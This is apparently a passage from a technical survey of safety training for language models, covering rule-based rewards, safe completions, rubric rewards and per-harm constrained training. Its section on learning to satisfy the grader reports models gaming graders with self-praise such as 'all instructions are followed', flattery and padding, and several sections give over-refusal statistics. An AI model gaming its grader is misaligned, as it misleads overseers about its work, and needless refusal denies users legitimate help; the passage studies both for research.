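The method starts with two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories, which in the paper's simplified example cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users at risk of self-harm, also acknowledges how the user feels. "Comply" means answering in full and applies to harmless requests near the boundary, such as summarising a news article about a crime.

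Mu and colleagues break these response types into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses, is judgemental or contains disallowed content. For a hard refusal, the rules require an apology and a refusal, treat judgemental language as unacceptable, and rank responses with disallowed content lowest. The group found that language models judge small statements like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy.

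For each proposition, the grader reads the prompt, the response, a description of the policy and a few examples, and answers yes or no. The method uses the probability of "yes", so a hesitant answer counts for less than a confident one. Multiplying the relevant probabilities also gives the chance that the response belongs to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". All these numbers are features, written $\phi_i$, and the total reward is

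$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R$ is the ordinary helpfulness reward and the weights $w_i$ set how much each feature matters.

To find the weights, the group had a language model write four responses to each training prompt, with known faults. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. The rules already determine how the responses should rank, so nobody has to label them. For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimises

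$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Hard refusals have only 20 features, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough.

### One refusal, scored

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, and the language model could respond with a short refusal, a refusal that lectures the user, or instructions. The table uses four propositions and three classes, with invented grader probabilities and helpfulness rewards. The class weights are 10 for ideal, −3.3 for unacceptable and −10 for disallowed, which Mu and colleagues chose by hand for a side experiment.

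| | Short refusal | Lecture | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apologises | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Refuses | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Judgemental | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Class: ideal | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Class: unacceptable | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Class: disallowed | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Rule-based reward | 9.4 | −1.2 | −10.0 |
| Helpfulness reward | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
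| Total reward | 10.4 | 0.8 | −6.0 |

An ideal refusal has to apologise and refuse without being judgemental or including disallowed content. For the lecture, multiplying the values for these four conditions gives $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 \times 0.98 = 0.17$. The unacceptable class gets $0.80 \times 0.98 = 0.78$ and the disallowed class gets 0.02. The three numbers are then rescaled to sum to one.

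The helpfulness reward alone would favour the instructions. The rules reverse that order, but only because their weights are large enough. With weights ten times smaller, the totals would be 1.9 for the short refusal, 1.9 for the lecture and 3.0 for the instructions, so training would favour the instructions. The fitting procedure prevents this by checking the total reward, including the score from whichever helpfulness model the developers use.

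### How much human labelling was left

The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, which they used to improve the grader's instructions and measure its accuracy. For comparison, they also trained a model on human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, roughly fifty times as many. When the group cut this human data down to 518 responses, the resulting model did slightly worse than both the rule-based model and the full human-data model, on safety and on over-refusal. (Different people labelled the two sets of 518, so this comparison is only approximate.)

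The figure of 518 leaves out the human comparisons still used for the helpfulness reward. The method also assumes that developers already have a moderation model that can detect unsafe requests, but one may not exist for a rare harm. Mu and colleagues say that developers without such a model might need extra work to obtain labels.

The grader needs to be large. The table shows its accuracy on the 518 responses, averaged over all the propositions and for disallowed content alone. The largest model is about the size of GPT-4.

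| Grader | Training compute, relative to largest | All propositions | Disallowed content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 7.4% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

The last column makes the small and medium graders look better than they are. The extra-small grader's 7.4% and the small grader's 92.5% add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the first nearly always answered yes, the second nearly always answered no, and only about 7% of the responses, or about 38, contained disallowed content. The large grader, with an accuracy of 96.9%, made about 16 mistakes on this proposition. If all of them were misses, it would have missed about two in five of the harmful responses. The true share is probably much lower, but the accuracy figure alone can't rule this out.

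Language models trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but they refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues suggest that a small grader mostly encourages refusal, so the language model learns little besides how to refuse well.

### Results against human feedback

Members of the research team judged responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each response. The last column gives results on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, where Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier judged the responses.

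| Training | No disallowed content (people) | Harmless prompts not refused (people) | No unsafe content (WildChat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The paper's headline score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human data. The rule-based model leads mostly because it over-refuses less. The human-data model did better on safety alone, and on WildChat the rule-based model gave unsafe responses four times as often. A high combined score is weak evidence of safety, because the model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, which also beats the human-data model.

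Part of the over-refusal may come from this dataset. The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, because the data included too few harmless prompts with a refusal that annotators had rated poorly. To fix this, the group added stock refusals to the data and trained again. Rules avoid this problem because they penalise any needless refusal the language model produces. Developers can also combine rules with human data. Adding the rule-based reward to the human-data reward model cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized model.

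The automatic labels that assigned each prompt a response type may explain some of the lost safety. People disagreed with about 15% of the "comply" labels, or more than 400 of the 2,855 training prompts. Where they were right, the rules rewarded the language model for answering a request it should have declined.

### Safe completions

OpenAI later moved away from using the prompt to decide whether a model should comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. They had found that o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, would give full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but would refuse to give them when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

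Safe-completion training grades the response instead. One model scores its safety, $s$, against a written policy for the relevant category of harm, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn a high $h$ by answering the question, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. Suppose full instructions have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0; a borderline answer has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, for a reward of 0.45; a good redirection has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6; and a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. Training favours the redirection, but it also rewards the borderline answer more than the bare refusal.

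Safe RLHF limits average harm across responses, whereas here a clear violation earns zero reward however safe the other responses are. Zero is also the lowest possible reward, so a dangerous recipe scores no lower than a safe but completely useless answer. If the safety grader fails to recognise the recipe as harmful, the recipe earns 1 instead of 0, which is the highest possible reward.

The best-controlled test compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model that differed only in its safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear, slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and about as safe elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures on those malicious requests were probably less severe. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of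 the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

For harms with few labels, the most relevant test used 620 prompts related to biological risks. The two matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in much more than their safety training. These results suggest that grading the response is at least as good as teaching a model when to refuse, even in a specialised field. They don't compare rules with labels, because o3 had also learned from written policies.

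### Rules for each prompt

Rule-based rewards apply the same propositions to every prompt of a given response type. Much recent work uses a rubric instead, a list of criteria written for a single prompt. Its wording matters a great deal, since *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that ambiguity in the text affects what training produces. In a common version, each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. With $g_k = 1$ if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not, the reward is

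$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user asks about mixing two medicines, and a rubric gives 5 points for explaining the danger, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist, and −8 for stating a lethal dose. With totals rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a response that does only the first two scores 1. A response that does all three scores 0.5, the same as one that says nothing useful. A failed safety criterion may therefore need to override the other points. Developers have mostly used rubrics for medicine, science and instruction-following. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, calls their use for agent safety underexplored.

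Another approach keeps a fixed pool of rules and picks the ones that suit each case. For *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, using published lists of harms as examples, and an algorithm kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of responses, the method looks for the five rules on which the two differ most, with a bonus for relevance to the prompt. Llama 3 70B scores both responses against those five rules, and the response with the higher average counts as the better one. Because the algorithm selects for variety, even a rare harm can have its own rule.

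Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the rules on which two responses' scores differ most are the most informative about which response is truly better. But a large difference can also come from a grading mistake. If two responses are equally good and the grader makes big errors on five of the 100 rules, those five will show the largest differences. In practice, a small model trained on many examples predicts which rules to use, which probably smooths out some of the errors.

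In their most useful experiment, the researchers used written rules to relabel pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, then trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the original human ones. With 5,000 pairs, the rule-labelled model scored 93.7 on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the right response, against 91.2 for the human-labelled model. The rule-labelled model did much better on questions that a model should decline (90.1% against 72.8% on one set) but worse on harmless questions with alarming words (89.6% against 94.0%). About two thirds of the test prompts call for a refusal. If refusals and answers counted equally, the lead would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.8, so the rules made the labels more cautious but only slightly better overall.

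### Checking the grader against people

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) applies graded rules to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the response is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The reward is the sum of the four scores. Removing the score for malicious content worsened results the most. Without it, a seven-billion-parameter model resisted 66.4% of jailbreak attempts, down from 98.4%.

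For each prompt, another language model first writes guidance for the grader, including what harmful content a response might contain. This may help with rare harms, because the grader no longer has to identify the danger without help. With guidance, the grader's average error relative to human scores fell from 0.158 to 0.101 for GPT-4o and from 0.279 to 0.201 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. But if the model writing the guidance has not learned about a danger, the grader may not check for it.

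GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human annotators 90% to 94% of the time across the four scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. This is good evidence that the grader works on typical responses, though Sun and colleagues say it doesn't rule out systematic biases. They also checked Llama Guard, which judged some of the final safety tests. Its labels matched human labels on 99% of the sampled responses from the trained model, but people had labelled all of those responses safe, so the check didn't test whether Llama Guard misses harmful ones.

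Training produced a fairly safe model even with the weaker grader. The base model responded safely 52.6% of the time on two sets of harmful prompts. Training raised this to 97.5% with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader and 98.7% with GPT-4o. The gap is probably so small because random grading errors tend to cancel out, though consistent errors about one kind of harm would not.

Over-refusal was again a problem. The base model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts across three benchmarks designed to provoke needless refusals, and training on harmful prompts raised this to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training, with rewards for recognising and answering them, lowered the rate to 22.3%, but the share of safe responses to harmful prompts also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

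### Learning to satisfy the grader

A language model trained against a grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as it can with any learned reward. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model learning to follow instructions began to add claims like "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the grader rewarded it for doing so. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and needless length among the tricks that have worked on graders.

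Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria the grader had newly begun to mark as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models.

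| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's assessment levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The stronger grader prevented most of this, but a steady share of the new credit was still undeserved.

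Both graders made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the errors, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a response that matched only the general topic. A safety rule such as "acknowledges the user's distress and gives no information about methods" has two parts, so graders would probably make the first kind of error when applying it. Splitting the rule into two propositions, as Mu and colleagues do, should make that error less likely.

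A better grader can't fix a rule that leaves something out. After a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges using the rubrics preferred it to the original model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded coverage. Similarly, safety training could produce a model that avoids every listed harm but is no safer, or even less safe, on a harm missing from the list.

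Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem. *AdvancedIF* trained a better grader and added two criteria for detecting responses meant to mislead it, and reports that this solved the problem in its experiments. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the language model never trains on the same rubric twice. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning signal that needs no second grader. They compare the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in view. Under the weak grader, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

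These remedies address errors that someone has noticed or that show up in overall quality. The experiments also concern medicine, science and instruction-following, where a typical grading mistake is to credit an answer with a point it never made. A safety grader more often has to notice harmful content, and there is much less evidence on how models learn during training to exploit a grader that misses it.

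### What a rule needs the grader to know

Propositions about the manner of a response apply to any harm. A grader that can spot judgemental language in a refusal about fraud can also spot it in a refusal about a harm nobody has labelled, and the same is true of apologies, threats and insults. The weights are attached to propositions rather than categories of harm, so thousands of examples about violence don't outweigh a few about child abuse.

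Recognising disallowed content, by contrast, requires knowledge of the particular harm. Mu and colleagues' method needs that knowledge both to sort prompts and to grade responses. Suppose the grader in the earlier example gives the bomb instructions only a 3% chance of containing disallowed content. The rules for a hard refusal also make complying unacceptable, so if the grader detects that the response complies, the instructions earn a total reward of about 0.5, still far below the refusal's 10.4. But if the system that sorts prompts also fails to detect the danger and labels the request "comply", full compliance becomes ideal. The instructions then score about 13 and the refusal about −2, so training teaches the model to give the instructions.

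Pretraining exposes a large grader to text about most known harms, and for many of them this text is probably a better source than a few dozen labels. A written rule can supply much of what the grader still lacks. In the BeaverTails example of a child who describes a teacher's abuse, a rule could state that the response must not suggest innocent reasons for the teacher's behaviour. The grader would then only have to recognise an excuse, which takes ordinary reading comprehension. Technical harms are harder to reduce to such a rule. OpenAI's policy for safe completions depends on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to wrongdoing, and judging that for a virology question takes expertise the grader may lack.

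Specific rules also cover only the harms that someone thought to include. Li and colleagues' pool of 100 rules came from GPT-4 and published lists, so it is likely to omit whatever both overlooked. A general rule against "anything harmful" would in principle cover the omissions, but the grader would then have to decide what counts as harmful, as it does with Constitutional AI's broad principles. Rules are easier to update once someone discovers a gap, because a new rule applies to every later response in training, whereas a cost model needs new labels and another round of fitting.

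Developers still need some labelled examples of the rare harm to check the grader. Mu and colleagues report accuracy for each proposition, and Sun and colleagues report agreement for each of their four scores, but neither group breaks the results down by kind of harm. This check needs far fewer labels than training does. If a grader recognised all of 60 independently chosen harmful responses of one kind, a developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty such responses. The responses would have to come from the language model late in its training, because by then training may have reinforced wordings that the grader misses.

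## Does it help to score each kind of harm separately?

A single cost hides which kind of harm it has measured, and a limit on its average lets good behaviour on common harms offset bad behaviour on a rare one. Developers could avoid this by telling harms apart in the cost itself. There are three designs:

- One cost model has an output for each category of harm. The categories share nearly all of the network and differ only in the last layer.
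- Several cost models each score one kind of harm, and each has its own limit and its own Lagrange multiplier.
- One cost covers every harm but rises with severity, so that a severe harm costs much more than a minor one.

Developers can put a separate limit on each output of a shared network, because sharing the network affects how accurate the scores are, while the limits affect how training uses the scores.

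### A limit for each harm

With $m$ costs and $m$ limits, the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C_j(x,y)\big] \le b_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, m$$

and each limit gets a multiplier:

$$\max_\theta \, \min_{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m \ge 0} \; J_R(\theta) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j \big(\mathbb{E}\big[C_j(x,y)\big] - b_j\big)$$

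Huang and colleagues state their one-shot method in this general form. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents SACPO with one safety function but extends it to several. Because SACPO trains for one goal at a time, each extra harm would probably require another round of preference training.

Suppose 95% of prompts get responses with a cost of −1, and the other 5%, all about one rare harm, get responses with a cost of +10. The average cost is $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 10 = -0.45$, which is below a pooled limit of zero. If the multiplier starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.04, Safe RLHF's update rule lowers the multiplier to 0.496. If the rare harm has its own limit of zero, its average cost of +10 is above the limit, and one update raises its multiplier from 0.5 to 0.61. That multiplier keeps rising until the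 language model changes its answers or the multiplier reaches a cap.

Scoring a rare harm separately works only if low costs on unrelated prompts can't cancel out high costs on the prompts where that harm can arise. Huang and colleagues average every cost over all the prompts. If a child-abuse cost is −3 on the 95% of prompts that have nothing to do with children and +10 on the rest, its average is −2.35, and the model meets the separate limit too. Developers therefore have to sort the prompts by category or use a cost that can't go below zero.

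Averaging also remains a problem inside each category, since safe answers about self-harm can still offset a dangerous one. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives each training example its own limit and multiplier. One of its experiments trained a LLaMA-7B model on instructions and 12,000 safety examples from BeaverTails. On the worst 5% of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under a limit on the average. Safe RLHF's released cost model classified 96% of the trained model's responses as harmless, compared with 53% or 78%, depending on the setting, under a limit on the average. The 78% figure varied widely between runs.

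Setting a limit for each example doesn't require a list of harms, but the limits cover only the examples collected. They also make labelling errors more damaging. A wrongly labelled example conflicts with similar examples that are labelled correctly, so the model has difficulty meeting its limit, and the multiplier on that limit keeps growing. A relaxed version of the method lets difficult examples exceed their limits but adds a penalty when they do, which should reduce the effect of labelling errors.

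### Two limits in one experiment

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model under two limits. At most 10% of its responses to harmful prompts could give real help with the harm, and at most 10% of its responses to harmless prompts could be refusals. The experiment shows how separate limits behave when the scores behind them are imperfect, though these two limits do not represent two categories of harm.

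The scores came from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model that had not been trained for the task. It ranked responses fairly well but greatly overestimated refusal. On harmless training prompts, it gave an average refusal probability of 0.18, though only 2% of the responses were refusals. The measured refusal rate therefore stayed above the limit, and the refusal multiplier rose even though the model being trained rarely refused. Training then pushed that model away from refusing any request, including harmful ones.

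Han shows that this follows from the update rule. If the average score is too high by $b$ and the multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the true rate ends up at $\varepsilon - b$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit. Here that would be $0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06$. A rate can't be negative, so the multiplier rises toward its cap. For a rare harm, a score that is too low is the greater danger. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12% of self-harm questions, but the scorer misses some of them and the measured rate is 7%. The 10% limit then appears to be met, so the multiplier falls to zero and the separate limit has no effect.

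Han corrects the scores with a curve that preserves their order. With about 200 labels per question, this correction reduced the errors in the averages to about 0.01. The table gives averages over three training runs, with harm measured on about 1,000 adversarial prompts and over-refusal on 100 harmless ones.

| Training | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Final harm multiplier | Final refusal multiplier |
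| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Two limits, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Two limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

The limits achieved little with raw scores. Correcting the scores removed more than a third of the remaining harmful responses but added about one refusal per 100 harmless prompts. One badly measured limit can apparently undo much of another's benefit. In a single run of a related version, deleting the faulty refusal limit cut harmful responses from 12.7% to 9.0%, and correcting both scores cut them to 7.1%.

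The 200 labels came from Qwen3.8-Max, a larger language model, so the correction depends on how accurately that model labels harm. The same model evaluated the final responses, which could have biased the results in the method's favor, but using another model's labels for the correction gave similar results. Most developers could get 200 labels on responses to relevant prompts, even for a rare harm, since language models can write the prompts. But the curve can only correct the average, so if the scorer gives a harmful excuse and a good answer the same score, they will still have the same score after the correction.

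Han drew the harmful training prompts from a benchmark with thirteen categories, but the categories affected only which prompts the model trained on. They all shared one harm score and one limit. Splitting the limit by category would also have required a different sampling plan, because training used 80 steps of eight prompts, or 640 in all, and a category that made up 0.3% of them would have come up about twice.

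### Many multipliers at once

Han trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to one prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO usually divides the rewards by their spread within the group before comparing them, and this interferes with multipliers. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the reward is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the harm score. The rewards differ by 0.2 when $\lambda = 0$ and by 1.0 when $\lambda = 4$. Dividing by the spread makes the two cases identical, so raising the multiplier has no effect. In Han's runs with this flaw, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and the model gave slightly more harmful responses than it did when trained with no limits.

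Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that with several costs, the same division makes a change to one multiplier also change the relative weight of the reward and of every other cost. To fix this, they standardise each cost separately within the group before applying the multipliers. This gave better control of the constraints in a grid game, a driving simulator and mathematical reasoning, but they did not test it on categories of harm.

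This fix could cause a new problem when each kind of harm has its own cost. If the child-abuse costs of several answers about cooking range from −3.01 to −2.99, standardising them makes these trivial differences as large as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by using yes-or-no costs, which are all equal when no response breaks the rule. Developers who use continuous costs would do better to apply each one only to relevant prompts.

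Their multipliers and the reward's weight also add up to a fixed total, so raising one limit's weight lowers the others even after the fix. With three limits and a reward at equal weight, each has 25%. If one limit's weight triples before rescaling, its share rises to 50% and the other three shares fall to about 17% each. A persistent false alarm in one category would therefore weaken both the pressure to meet the other limits and the incentive to be helpful.

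Setting more limits makes false alarms more likely. If each of 14 categories has a 5% chance of seeming to exceed its limit through sampling noise, and the errors are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one will. Even a single multiplier can be hard to control. For *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues had to cap it because uncapped updates could make the model collapse. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the stability problem by modifying the update used in training that maximises some preference scores and puts limits on others. Even with better convergence, training would still depend on how accurate those scores are.

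### Where other methods use categories

Several methods score harms by category without giving each category its own limit in training. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trains a reasoning model with a safety reward from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores topics such as harassment, hate and violence separately. But the final reward is one number, the safety reward multiplied by a check on the response's format. Girgis and colleagues describe a reward model that scores politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety separately, but its single safety score covers all kinds of harm. Training adds the four scores with equal weights.

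Two other methods use category scores only while the system is answering users. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) takes the highest of 13 category scores, so a response counts as safe only if it scores low on every one. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) estimates a separate risk for each category, since one prompt can involve several harms, and adjusts the model's internal activations accordingly. A training cost could also use the highest score, which would stop a low score in one category from offsetting a high one in another. However, averaging that cost over responses would still let safe responses offset harmful ones.

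Cat-DPO, a category-adaptive form of DPO from 2026, is probably the closest match to category limits in training. *Every Sample Counts* cites it as extending constrained training to categories of unsafe content.

### Grading by severity

A severity-graded cost would make the pooled limit harder to satisfy when a rare harm is serious. In the earlier example, raising the cost of the rare harm from 10 to 25 changes the average from −0.45 to +0.30, which fails. Developers can learn such a scale from graded labels with ordinal regression, which sets cut-off points $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3$ for minor, moderate and severe harm and assumes

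$$p(\text{severity at least } k \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - \tau_k\big)$$

Setting $\tau_1 = 0$ keeps zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. The grades also put costs for different prompts on a common scale, which rankings of responses to one prompt do not.

Safe RLHF-V has the labels to score each kind of harm separately but doesn't use them in its cost. Ji and colleagues built a dataset of images and prompts in 20 categories and graded harmful responses as minor, moderate or severe. A guard model trained on these grades classified entries as safe or unsafe with 85% accuracy, compared with 78% for a version trained on yes-or-no labels. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from 47% of safe entries to 20%, while the share of harmful entries caught also fell, from 93% to 87%.

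Safe RLHF-V trains its cost model on comparisons and yes-or-no labels, as the original Safe RLHF does, and uses one cost and one multiplier in training. GPT-4o preferred Qwen2-VL-7B's responses after this training to its responses before it in 68.9% of comparisons on safety and 72.0% on helpfulness. These results support constrained training on images but are not evidence for severity-graded costs.

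A harm's severity grade also depends heavily on how the grades are defined. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues defined severe harm as harm to groups rather than to an individual, and graded harm that could kill individuals as "moderate". By that definition, an answer that encourages one person's suicide is not severe, so grading would do little to raise its weight. In Safe RLHF-V's guide to grading images, by contrast, direct incitement to suicide is severe. A rare harm also has few examples at each grade, so its costs would depend mostly on what the model had learned about severity from other harms.

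### What thirty labels can support

Scoring each harm separately shows when one is neglected, but it doesn't add any information about that harm. If developers split 10,000 labels among separate cost models, a category with a 0.3% share gets 30 labels. Holding out a tenth of those would leave 27 for training and three for testing.

Safe RLHF-V gives some idea of how little that is. Ji and colleagues trained reward and cost models on different amounts of data and measured their accuracy.

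| Training pairs | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, which response is more helpful | 82.2% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| Cost model, which response is more harmful | 54.5% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 66.1% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

With 5,000 pairs, the cost model ranked harm barely better than guessing. Splitting all 30,000 pairs evenly among the 20 categories would leave only 1,500 for each. A model for one category may need less data because its task is narrower, but wholly separate cost models still look like a poor choice for rare harms.

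A shared network with separate outputs is more promising. It computes a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ from the prompt and response, and each output weighs them in its own way:

$$C_j(x,y) = w_j \cdot \phi(x,y) + a_j$$

All 10,000 labels help train the features, and only $w_j$ and $a_j$ are specific to the rare harm. If the network has learned from fraud and violence examples to distinguish a warning from an instruction, the self-harm output can reuse that distinction. The 9,970 other labels can also serve as negative examples for self-harm if annotators checked every category.

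The output still has thousands of weights to fit with 30 positive examples, so developers would normally keep it close to the outputs for other harms unless the data strongly favour a difference. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In a simple version, people give numerical harm scores, and a common model's average error on category $j$ is $\bar{e}_j$ over $n_j$ examples. The best correction is then

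$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}\;\bar{e}_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of errors within a category and $\tau$ is the spread of true average errors between categories. With $\sigma = 4$ and $\tau = 1$, 30 examples justify 65% of the apparent correction, three examples 16%, and 5,000 examples nearly all of it. If the 30 examples suggest that self-harm costs are 2 points too low, the model raises them by 1.3.

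This protects the rare category from noise but assumes that it resembles the others. If self-harm costs are in fact 6 points too low, the same rule raises them by only 3.9. A network trained mostly on instructions for crimes may also have no feature for an answer that makes excuses for an abuser, as in the BeaverTails example of the child and the teacher, and then no choice of output weights can separate that answer from a good one.

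*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence on how much a single boundary misses. It compares detectors that learn one constraint with detectors that learn several and with a small standard neural network. The table shows detection scores for five categories with Llama-2-7B.

| Category | One constraint | Several constraints | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
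| Animal abuse | 60.0 ± 18.0 | 93.0 ± 1.0 | 96.0 |
| Child abuse | 85.0 ± 8.0 | 91.8 ± 2.2 | 92.8 |
| Discrimination | 86.0 ± 2.0 | 92.8 ± 1.8 | 88.9 |
| Self-harm | 90.0 ± 3.0 | 93.0 ± 2.0 | 92.6 |
| Drug abuse | 93.7 ± 0.8 | 93.7 ± 0.8 | 95.1 |

A single constraint did worst on animal abuse, which is uncommon in BeaverTails and unlike most of its other harms. But on Qwen2-1.5B, one constraint and several constraints both scored 93.5 for animal abuse, so the failure depends on the language model as well as the category. The standard network also matched or beat the several-constraint detector in most comparisons, so a more flexible detector may bring much of the benefit without a separate part for each harm. These results concern detection, and a detector that works well on fixed responses can still fail once a language model trains against it.

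### Overlapping and missing categories

When one response belongs to several categories, its penalties add up. If a response about a bombing has a cost of 3 for violence and 3 for terrorism, with both multipliers at 0.5, it loses 3 points of reward, twice what it would lose for either cost alone. The multipliers adjust to this during training, but they become hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues prove that the best multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the costs depends on the prompt alone, but overlapping categories can violate that condition. If the violence and terrorism costs were always equal, multipliers of 0.6 and 0 would produce the same model as 0.3 and 0.3. A developer who saw a multiplier of zero for terrorism might wrongly conclude that the model had no problem with terrorism, so it is better to monitor the average cost in each category.

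Harms outside the list are a more serious gap. If category costs replace the general one, a harmful response that fits no category gets a low cost from every output, so no multiplier rises. The list can also be fairly arbitrary. Safe RLHF-V's list of 20 categories puts sexual content involving minors under sexual crimes, while its severity guide has a separate heading for child exploitation. Child exploitation would share a limit with other sexual crimes under the list but have its own under the guide. Developers can reduce the risk of missing unlisted harms by keeping a general harm cost, with its own limit, alongside the category costs. Training on unlisted harms then depends on that general cost, which has the same shortage of labels as before.

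## What can a safety classifier at inference time add?

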